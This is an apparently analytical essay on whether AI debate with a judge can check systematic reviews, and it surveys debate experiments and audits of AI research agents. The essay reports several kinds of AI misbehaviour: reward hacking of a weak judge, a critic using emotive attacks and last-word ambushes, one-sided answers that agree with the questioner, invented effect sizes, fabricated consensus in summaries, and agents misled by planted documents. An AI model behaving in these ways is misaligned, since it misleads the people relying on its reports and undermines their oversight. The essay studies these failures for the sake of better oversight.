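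These results are a strong argument against making Alice lose whenever Bob proves a mistake. If she copied data as carefully as these reviewers and Bob found every error, she would lose about 85% of debates about whole reviews. But correcting the errors did not change the significance of 93% of the recalculated meta-analyses. Having two people extract the data is a standard precaution, which 83% of the reviews reported taking. The title of *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) states the finding of a randomised trial with 100 postgraduate students.

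It would be fairer to make Bob show that his correction changes the conclusion. For a copying error this takes little extra work, since the judge confirms the right number and a computer repeats the calculation. Bob may need several corrections before the conclusion changes, and the judge would have to check each one. But this rule works only when a formula connects the studies to the conclusion, because if Alice weighed the evidence informally, nobody can rerun her judgement with one number changed.

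### Repeating the whole review

Correcting known errors might miss other problems, so some researchers have independently repeated several steps of a review. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) did this for ten health reviews in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*. Two information specialists reran the database searches, and about half of the searches returned a number of records that differed from the original by more than 10%. Two other researchers, who hadn't seen the original results, chose the eligible studies from those the original reviewers had read in full, extracted the data and calculated the pooled result.

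At first, eight of the ten results differed from the original by more than 10% in the estimate or its margin of error. Only one differed in direction or significance, and that difference disappeared after the team investigated the discrepancies and corrected its own mistakes. Ten reviews provide only weak evidence about the true rate of such differences, which could be as high as 28%. The team had also chosen reviews that reported their methods unusually well.

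An older study that Hamilton and colleagues describe found more serious consequences. Ford and colleagues checked eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome and found that six of them had missed 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35 others. They also found 80 extraction errors. Correcting everything reversed the significance of four out of 16 meta-analyses, but those reversals came from many corrections together. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* reported results closer to Hamilton and colleagues'. Adding missed data and re-extracting the rest produced mostly small differences, which rarely changed the interpretation.

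### The same results in terms of stability

In a simple vote, removing one study can turn a bare majority into a tie but cannot reverse it, because the gap between the two sides changes by only one. Removing a sixth of the studies, the median in the retraction data, can overturn a majority only if at most 7 in 12 (58%) of the original studies were favourable. Such a vote has a ρ of at least 7. A conclusion supported by two thirds of the studies would always survive the removal of a sixth.

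But a meta-analysis is a weighted average, so one large or extreme trial can reverse a result that most of the studies support. The translation leaves out the studies' weights and effect sizes, so it makes some meta-analyses look safer from a single retraction than they are.

For the extraction errors, the translation misleads in the other direction. About 17% of trials had an error, and 6.6% of the corrected meta-analyses changed significance, so the doubt about the conclusion was less than half the doubt about a typical trial. With ρ = 4, 17% doubt about each study could become 68% doubt about the conclusion. The two figures are so far apart because ρ allows for errors in the worst possible arrangement. The reviewers' mistakes were scattered, and many were too small to turn a favourable trial into an unfavourable one. A dishonest Alice would choose her errors more carefully, so the low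 rate of reversals is reassuring only about reviewers who were trying to get the right answer. (The comparison is also rough because the 17% includes the ambiguous errors and the 6.6% doesn't.)

### Studies that the review left out

Bob can also attack a review for omitting a study. He produces one that meets Alice's inclusion rules but isn't on her list, and the judge reads it to confirm that it belongs there. In a large literature, though, one omitted study seldom changes much. In the earlier example of a hundred trials, adding one unfavourable trial reduces the odds that the drug works from about 7.5:1 to 6:1, and it would take about nine such trials to bring them to 1:1.

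Alice has a harder task if Bob simply says that her search was incomplete. No single leaf can prove him wrong, because her claim covers every study she didn't include. The judge can check a sample of the papers she rejected, but this only loosely limits how many she could have wrongly excluded. McCreanor and colleagues excluded 5,563 papers from their review of quality of life based on titles and abstracts alone. If a judge checked 300 of these at random and found no mistakes, the judge could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the exclusions were wrong. As many as 55 papers could still be missing from a review that included 60.

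Reviewers do miss studies at this stage. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) compared an AI system, otto-SR, with people. During screening, people kept 81.7% of the papers that belonged in the reviews, and otto-SR kept 96.7%. The system then repeated 12 Cochrane reviews, and the first version of the paper reports that the original authors had probably missed a median of two eligible studies per review.

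The repeated reviews included 114 eligible studies in total, compared with 64 in the originals, although some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches. People checked the system's selections and data before calculating the new results. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that two reviews gained a significant result and one lost one. Significance did not change in the other nine, even though the total number of studies nearly doubled, so omitting a single study would probably have changed significance even less often.

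A second search can show roughly how many studies are missing. Suppose Alice found 80 eligible studies, and an independent search finds 50, of which 40 are on her list. Since she found 40 of those 50, she seems to have found about 80% of the available studies, which suggests a total of 100. The estimate assumes that studies missed by one search are no harder for the other to find. Unpublished studies break this assumption because both searches miss them.

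### Results that nobody published

Publication bias can produce a literature that is stable but wrong. Suppose a drug does nothing, so half of its trials come out favourable by chance. Researchers publish every favourable trial but only half of the unfavourable ones. Two thirds of the published trials will be favourable, which gives ρ = 4. If Alice lists every published trial and reports each one correctly, Bob will find no error in her count. With a thousand published trials, he would have to produce about 333 unpublished ones to show that the evidence is evenly divided. The judge can't detect this bias from ρ, which measures only errors in the listed studies.

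Bob's best evidence would be a pattern across the whole literature. If small studies report larger benefits than big ones, one possible reason is that researchers didn't publish small studies with disappointing results. Panagiotou and colleagues found evidence of such a pattern in 22% of 23,561 Cochrane meta-analyses. In about half of those, the effect still appeared in at least two studies, so finding the effect in two studies doesn't rule out publication bias.

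This 22% doesn't measure how often publication bias reverses a conclusion, because small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons, such as treating sicker patients. Xing and colleagues point out that the usual tests for this pattern have little power when there are few studies or the results vary a lot, and that the tests often disagree. Bob could search a trial registry for completed trials with no published results, and the judge could confirm each one, but a registry entry without results wouldn't show which way the trial came out.

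### Disputes that turn on one item

An inclusion rule caused the one meaningful difference that Hamilton and colleagues found before their corrections. The original reviewers had a reason for leaving out a study whose follow-up was much longer than the others', but the replication team's coordinator hadn't passed it on. Whether the pooled result was significant depended on how the replicators handled that study. In a debate, Alice and Bob could agree on every number and argue only about the rule. The judge would need to read one study and make a small judgement about whether its follow-up was too long.

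Removing one retracted trial reversed the direction of the estimated difference in a review comparing two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene. Xu and colleagues report that with four trials, women taking letrozole had on average 0.40 fewer dominant follicles (the ones likely to release an egg), with a margin of error wide enough to include no difference. Without the retracted trial, they had 0.20 more, with a very narrow margin. A Canadian guideline on infertility cited the review in advising against drugs of letrozole's type for some couples.

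The judge could settle that dispute by looking up the retraction, a simple check that reviewers often skip. Of the reviews that pooled retracted trials, 38% were published after the first of those trials was retracted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. The judge's task is much harder before a retraction. The median retracted trial had been in print for 21 months before retraction, and only 28% had any statement about whether the data were available. A judge who read a fabricated trial before its retraction might have seen nothing wrong with it.

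A dispute about shared data can also be about one fact, such as whether two reports describe the same patients, which the judge can check by comparing them. Counting the same participants twice was one of the original reviewers' errors in the reviews that Hamilton and colleagues repeated. As with a copying error, Bob would still have to show that removing the duplicate changes the conclusion.

Some arithmetic mistakes are just as easy to check, and large enough to matter. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* examined the 20 most cited meta-analyses in strength training and found statistical errors in 85% of them. Of the effects larger than 3.0 standard deviations, 60% came from mistaking the standard error for the standard deviation. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people in the group, so with 25 people this mistake makes an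 effect look five times as large. An ordinary effect of 0.6 becomes 3.0. To prove the mistake, Bob only has to show the judge one line of the original paper.

A comparison of two drugs for nausea after surgery, droperidol and granisetron, was much harder to settle with one check. Across 19 trials, patients on droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick. Journals later retracted 16 of those trials, and the remaining three slightly favored droperidol, with a margin of error that included no difference. A judge who confirmed one retraction would still have had 18 trials to consider. Bob would have had to establish all 16 retractions or find a common reason to distrust those trials, such as a shared author.

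## What experiments with debate and AI-written reports have found

Researchers usually test debate on questions with known answers, so that they can tell when the judge is wrong. Few scientific literatures offer such questions, so most of the evidence on debate comes from tests with handwritten digits, short stories, mathematics and programming. In nearly all of these tests, one quotation, calculation or test case can establish the answer. Audits of reports written by AI research agents have found that a report can cite its sources accurately and still give an unbalanced account of the evidence.

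### Six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper included a small experiment. Two debaters see an image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset, but the judge doesn't. The honest debater names the right digit and the dishonest one names a wrong digit. They then take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has seen six. They can't lie about a pixel, but they can choose which ones to reveal. The judge is a small neural network that picks whichever of the two digits fits the pixels better.

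The network identified the right digit 59.4% of the time when it was shown six random pixels. When debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the network chose among ten digits in the first test and only two in the second.

The dishonest debater did much better when it didn't have to name a digit in advance. The judge then picked from all ten digits, any wrong answer counted as a win for the dishonest debater, and the honest debater's share of wins fell to 74.4%. With four pixels it fell from 85.2% to 59.7%. Without a commitment, the dishonest debater can wait to see which pixels the honest debater reveals and then steer the judge towards any wrong digit that still fits them. Alice can do the same in a synthesis until she commits to her counts.

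The digit game resembles evidence synthesis in that a single pixel proves very little and the judge has to combine several. But the judge combined only six, and all of them were genuine. The rules also let debaters reveal only pixels with ink, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s. Similarly, if a report lists only the papers it used, Bob can't point to what is missing.

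### Stories that the judge can't read

Most later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael describes the usual setup, in which two debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words argue for different answers. The judge hasn't read the story, but the debaters can show the judge certified quotations from it. Researchers compare this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that has an even chance of being wrong.

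*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in early experiments, debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. A 2023 experiment by Michael's team found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. For the human debates, the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and that their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

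Akbir Khan and others found that judges became more accurate as AI debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as AI consultants became more persuasive. Their AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which may have exaggerated the difference between debate and consultancy. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better-calibrated judge and a Llama model trained to debate, and still found an advantage for debate. Google DeepMind found no such advantage on tests like GPQA and MMLU, where debaters had no text hidden from the judge to quote.

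A hidden story is a much easier subject for debate than a research literature. One author wrote the story, so its sentences rarely contradict each other, and a debater can often settle a question by quoting a few lines. If one line establishes that the narrator's brother is a pilot, the judge doesn't have to weigh it against forty others. In a dispute about a drug, Bob can quote a genuine sentence from an unfavourable trial and Alice can quote another from a favourable one, and the judge learns only that both trials exist.

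Guan and Hou also used QuALITY when they tried to train prover-estimator debate. Their main runs used a very small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, and a stronger commercial model ruled on the last subclaim of each debate. After training, the estimator's accuracy was still around 60%, and the prover behaved almost exactly as it had before. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, though the larger one trained for only 120 rounds, which took four days.

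Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, but their transcript suggests that the models simply couldn't do their jobs. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%, even when it was given the passage. An experiment with such models can't show whether the rewards work. Guan and Hou also kept the argument trees shallow and didn't test obfuscated arguments, so the experiment is weak evidence about the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

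### Training against a gullible judge

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested debate as a training method on competition mathematics. One model plays both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour her, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. For comparison, the team trained another copy of Alice with the same judge but without Bob.

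Without Bob, training led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

| How the team trained Alice | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The gain at the peak is only two percentage points, but the stability probably matters more, because developers working on a task with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

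This worked only after the team limited Bob's critiques to 150 words. In earlier runs, his critiques kept getting longer and he won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that even with the limit Bob used bold type, capital letters and warnings of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. They concede that the limit may also prevent him from explaining subtle mistakes.

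In a debate about a review, Bob could easily show within 150 words that Alice had misread one trial, for example by writing "Study 846 found no improvement, as its second table shows." He would struggle to explain within that limit why dozens of small overlaps make a literature less convincing than it looks. The judge in this experiment also read Alice's whole solution, so the result doesn't show that reading one step would have been enough.

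Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent project by Wells and colleagues, who trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on easier problems. Alice's solutions became more accurate there too, but the judge's verdicts got worse. Bob learned to condemn every solution in emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the game, Bob began by agreeing with the solution and then attacked it in his final speech, when Alice could no longer reply.

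Alice could keep improving despite this because a good solution still had a better chance than a bad one. For a similar reason, Brown-Cohen and Kenton care little about what Bob does. Developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they can tolerate a Bob who lies if his attacks make her more careful. But someone who wants to know whether a particular review is sound needs a reliable verdict, and the verdicts deteriorated in the project by Wells and colleagues.

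### How much the opponent contributes

Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, looked for the same effects without training any models. It took 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than 50,000 texts: 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique. A weaker model scored them. Picking the highest-scoring of ten solutions imitates training Alice to please the judge, and picking the most damaging of ten critiques imitates training Bob to win.

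Without a critique, picking the solutions the judge rated highest made the programming answers less accurate. Adding a critique reversed this and also reduced judge hacking on the formal proofs. But an ordinary critique helped about as much as the most damaging of ten critiques. On the formal proofs, giving Claude more time to think worked better than debate.

Here, a Bob who made no special effort to win did as well as one who did. This raises doubts about the single-path check, which relies on Bob attacking the weakest point in Alice's case. The questions may have been too easy for the extra effort to matter, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that it couldn't have detected a small benefit. A synthesis with one misclassified study among 1,024 would better test how hard Bob looks.

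The critiques were also weaker because the team turned off the model's private reasoning to save money. Bob often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust him. Bob would avoid this if he read a thousand papers before speaking.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal changed Bob's role so that the critic could agree with a solution if it seemed right. The exchange therefore wasn't strictly adversarial, and one commenter called it a "scaffolded grader". Compared with consultancy, debate clearly raised the judge's accuracy in five of eight combinations of models and subjects, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, because the critic could offer something concrete, such as a test case that made a program fail. Letting the two sides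 answer each other afterwards added almost nothing.

Some of the weaker judges summarised the arguments instead of checking them. The stronger judges also deferred to the critic. In one pair of models, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop is probably because the questions critics get wrong are harder, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were mostly agreeing with the critic without checking. Such a judge would be a poor choice for deciding whether a trial has a high risk of bias, because it would tend to adopt Bob's opinion.

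Competition between debaters can make results worse. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, asked pairs of models whether another model's response contained a mistake. When the two had to argue opposite sides, four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model working alone. Debaters misstated what the task required and made overconfident claims.

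The same paper proves that competition between debaters doesn't by itself guarantee that the judge learns anything. In the worst case, neither debater's statements convey any information about the truth, and a sensible judge ignores them. The proof assumes that debaters lose nothing by talking and that the judge can't penalise a lie, so it doesn't cover debates where Bob can open a trial report and point to a number. It is more worrying for disputes that can't be checked against a document, such as whether the patients who dropped out of 40 trials would have changed the result.

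### A debate over conflicting articles

Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, tested something closer to evidence synthesis. Their system decides whether a health claim is true by searching the web and collecting ten articles. A model judges whether each article is relevant ($r$, 0 or 1) and whether it supports or refutes the claim ($v$, +1 or −1). The article also gets a weight $w$ from 0 to 6, one point for each of six features such as a description of the experiment, a statement of its limitations and a report of statistical significance. The system then calculates an agreement score:

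$$\sigma=\frac{\sum r\,w\,v}{\sum r\,w}.$$

If σ is at least 0.7 or at most −0.7, the weighted vote determines the verdict. Otherwise two AI debaters argue, one with the supporting articles and one with the refuting ones. After each round, a third model either gives a verdict or continues the debate, for at most five rounds. The scores below combine the share of true and false claims that the system recognised with the share of its true and false verdicts that were right.

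| Set of claims | Number of claims | Share settled by the vote | Score with the vote alone | Score with debate added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 65% | 85.5 | 83.1 |
| TREC-Health | 113 | 50% | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| HealthFC | 327 | 58% | 74.3 | 82.4 |

Debate helped on two of the three sets and hurt on the third. The changes on the two smaller sets amount to only about four claims each, and the table gives the best of three runs. The improvement on HealthFC is harder to dismiss because it amounts to about 26 claims.

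The way the system handles disagreement would mislead a judge about a real body of research. Suppose eight equally good articles support a claim and two refute it. The agreement score is 0.6, so the case goes to debate. But the system gives each debater the same number of articles, so the judge hears about two articles on each side and never learns that the split was eight to two. The weights are also crude, because a fabricated trial can have all six features.

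This differs from a single-path check because the judge reads every argument from both sides, and ten articles are few enough to read in full. A more direct test would give the debaters several hundred sources with a known overall answer and let the judge open only one or two. Experimenters could plant different faults, such as one misread trial, a dataset reported twice or a slight bias in every weight, and see which ones Bob can expose.

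### Experts settling disputes about AI reports

In one study, Huang and colleagues did have human specialists judge disputes about AI-written reports. On their own, the specialists judged only 60.8% of test claims correctly. The researchers then showed them verdicts from AI verifiers, which had to supply evidence whenever they disagreed with the current verdict on a claim. The specialist compared the two cases and changed the verdict only if the verifier's was better. After three rounds with increasingly capable verifiers, accuracy reached 90.9%.

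The specialists used their own judgment when the AI disagreed with them. In one round, the specialist had been wrong and the verifier right on about 28% of the test claims, and the specialist accepted the correction in four fifths of those cases. On another 16%, the specialist had been right and the verifier wrong, and the specialist gave in about one time in six. The disputes also took much less time than the original checks. Huang and colleagues report that the three rounds together took about a third of the experts' total time.

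These are the most encouraging results for using debate on syntheses, because the judges were people and the claims came from real research reports. Some caution is needed, though. Specialists looked at the same claims up to four times, and a second look might have helped even without an AI verifier. Most of the test claims contained planted errors, such as a misattributed citation or a reversed cause and effect. Each dispute was about one sentence, and nobody asked the specialists whether a report's overall conclusion followed from its evidence.

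### Accurate citations and poor conclusions

Audits of research agents often assess citations and conclusions separately. DeepResearch Bench, one of the best-known tests, has 100 PhD-level research tasks. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, it scores a report on coverage, depth and instruction-following, and separately calculates the percentage of its citations that support the text. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy on this test ranging from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for Claude with search. A report could do well on all these measures and still draw the wrong conclusion.

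In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sources that AI systems cite support the systems' statements. They put 303 questions, including 168 on contested subjects, to systems available in August 2025. For each answer, they built one table showing which sources each statement cites and another showing which sources actually support it. Comparing the tables shows how many of the citations are accurate.

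OpenAI's GPT-5 deep research agent did best, with 79.1% of its citations accurate, but 54.7% of its answers to contested questions gave only one side. When the researchers asked about the same controversy from opposite directions, the agent's answers could support the questioner's position both times. The wording of many questions encouraged this, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A one-sided answer also isn't always wrong, because the evidence sometimes favours one side. Still, a judge who checked the citations in two opposing answers might find nothing wrong with either.

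An agent's search can bias its report before the agent starts writing. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a public research agent investigate 36 questions using a fixed collection of documents. They ranked the supporting documents first in some runs and the opposing ones first in others. After the agent had read two documents, the average direction of its evidence differed by 0.58 between the two orders, on a scale from −1 to 1. In 49% of runs, the documents it had read pointed in a different direction from the whole collection.

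The agent's early reading also influenced what it searched for next. By the fourth round, 64% of the paired runs used different queries. On questions from medical systematic reviews, the order had less effect, about 0.24 for two smaller models. Xiao and colleagues measured the documents the agents read, not the conclusions they wrote, so an agent that recognised its sample as skewed might have done better than these figures suggest.

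An agent may retrieve the right documents and still reach a false conclusion. *DRNoise* (2026) describes planting a single plausible document with a false conclusion among an agent's sources. Agents often adopted the false conclusion on questions they had previously answered correctly, sometimes after retrieving the evidence that refuted it. Bob would be useful here because he could show the judge the planted document and the records that contradict it.

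### Reproducing Cochrane's conclusions

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, scored AI agents' conclusions directly. They turned more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions and tested agents on 268 reviews published too recently for the models to have seen in training. Software blocked access to the reviews, so the agents had to work from other sources. The researchers broke each conclusion into separate facts and gave each agent a score from 0 to 1. The score combines the share of the agent's facts that the review supports with the share of the review's facts that the agent covers.

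The best agent in the main experiment scored 0.337, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. Cochrane's own conclusion scored 0.95. Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of conclusions in the main experiment contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. OpenEvidence, a commercial tool for doctors, scored 0.522 with no reviews blocked, and about half of its conclusions contained such a contradiction.

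An agent can get the main answer right and still score low, because it loses points for true facts that the review doesn't mention, and Cochrane reviews have their own omissions. Two doctors who classified the same facts agreed only moderately on whether the review supported them (kappa 0.52).

The causes of failure are more informative for debate. In 18 of the 20 agent logs that the researchers read in detail, the agent made mistakes while combining evidence, and in six it chose or retrieved the wrong sources (some logs had both problems). Some agents reported effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources, which Bob could expose by asking for the page. Others overstated the certainty of evidence that reviewers had called very uncertain. The judge can't settle that complaint by checking a single source, because certainty depends on the whole body of evidence.

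### Agreement that nobody reached

When a research system divides work among several agents, one of them has to merge the findings and can leave out disagreements. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, studied this in 90 simulated meetings of a crisis committee with a fixed budget. AI agents argued from supplied documents while the experimenters introduced shocks, such as contradictory instrument readings, to produce a deadlock. Another model then summarised each meeting, and a stronger one checked whether the record supported each sentence of the summary.

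On average, the record supported 29% of the sentences after high-conflict meetings and 18% after low-conflict ones. Sending the unsupported sentences back for correction raised these figures to 62% and 59%. If fewer than 95% were supported after three attempts, the system published a list of unresolved disagreements instead of a summary. This happened in 75% of the high-conflict meetings and 60% of the low-conflict ones.

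The experiment made invented agreement likely because its instructions pushed the summariser towards consensus and gave it no way to report that there wasn't one. The first drafts scored even worse when there was less conflict, so many of the unsupported sentences may have had nothing to do with hiding disagreement. No person checked the stronger model's decisions. The choice of checker still made a large difference. When the summariser's own model was the checker, it approved unsafe compromises 86% of the time.

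Readers may not notice the problem from the writing. Of 33 people who compared summaries, two thirds found the uncorrected version more fluent and diplomatic. After seeing the record of the worst deadlock, 76% considered the system's version more faithful to the evidence. Bob would need that kind of record too. If one sub-agent concludes that a drug works, another concludes that it doesn't, and the final report calls the evidence "broadly supportive", he can win by showing the judge the two findings, unless the system has deleted them and left him only the report's wording to argue about.

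### What a report would have to record

A reader of today's AI research reports can usually follow a citation from a sentence to a source. That is one kind of branch, and GPT-5's reports in the *DeepTRACE* audit had about 200 of them each. But most of the disputes in evidence synthesis concern decisions that citations don't show. For a judge to settle those by checking one path, the report would have to come with a record like this:

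| What the report records | What Bob could then claim | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Every search, and every document it returned | Alice left out an eligible study | The study and the inclusion rule |
| The reason for each exclusion | The reason is false | The excluded paper |
| The passage behind each figure | Alice copied the figure wrongly | The passage |
| Each appraisal, with the instructions Alice followed | The appraisal breaks the instructions, or the instructions are biased | One paper or one instruction |
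| Each source's weight, given the sources before it | The weight is too high | The source and the earlier ones it overlaps with |
| The datasets, patients, instruments and authors behind each source | Two sources count the same patients | Two papers |
| The findings of each sub-agent | The summary hides a disagreement | Two findings |
| The rule that turns the weights into a conclusion | Correcting an error changes the answer | One calculation |

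The most obvious gap is the lack of weights and a rule for combining them. If a report says that the evidence is mixed but favours the drug, Alice hasn't committed to a total that Bob can split in half. She could use likelihood ratios, but a precisely stated vote or weighted average would also be enough.

Dependence is harder to record because it concerns combinations of sources. A thousand papers make 499,500 pairs, too many to compare individually in writing. Alice could instead list identifying details for each paper, such as its trial registration number, hospitals, questionnaire and laboratory. A computer can find the matches, and Bob can look for any she left out. This would show if ten papers used the same dataset or 200 studies used the same questionnaire, but not whether the questionnaire was biased.

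For exclusions, a list of documents may not be enough, because the agent also decides what to read next and when to stop. Xiao and colleagues show how a fuller record could help. They first predict the direction of every document in a collection of $N$, then correct the average prediction $\bar m$ using the documents that the agent opened:

$$\hat\theta=\bar m+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\frac{Y_t-m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}.$$

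Here $K$ is the maximum number of rounds, $Y_t$ is the actual direction of the document opened in round $t$, and $m_t$ is its predicted direction. The record contains $p_t$, the chance that the agent would choose that document, and $s_t$, the chance that it would still be searching in round $t$. If the agent was ten times as likely to open a document as it would be picking at random, that document's correction gets a tenth of the weight.

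A stabilised version of this formula reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23 for the public agent. Most of the improvement came from predicting the unread documents, which alone reduced the error to 0.24. The method requires every document to have had some chance of selection. If a fifth of the collection was out of the agent's reach, the true average could lie anywhere in a range 0.4 wide, however good the record is. The collection may also be incomplete, so Bob would still need to run his own searches.

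Someone other than Alice should keep part of the record. The software that runs an agent can log its searches and the documents it opens as they happen, in a log the agent can't edit later. But only the agent can supply the weights, and it could choose them to fit a conclusion it has already reached. Developers could make this harder by fixing the rule for combining sources before the search begins, and by having the agent appraise each trial's methods before it sees the results.
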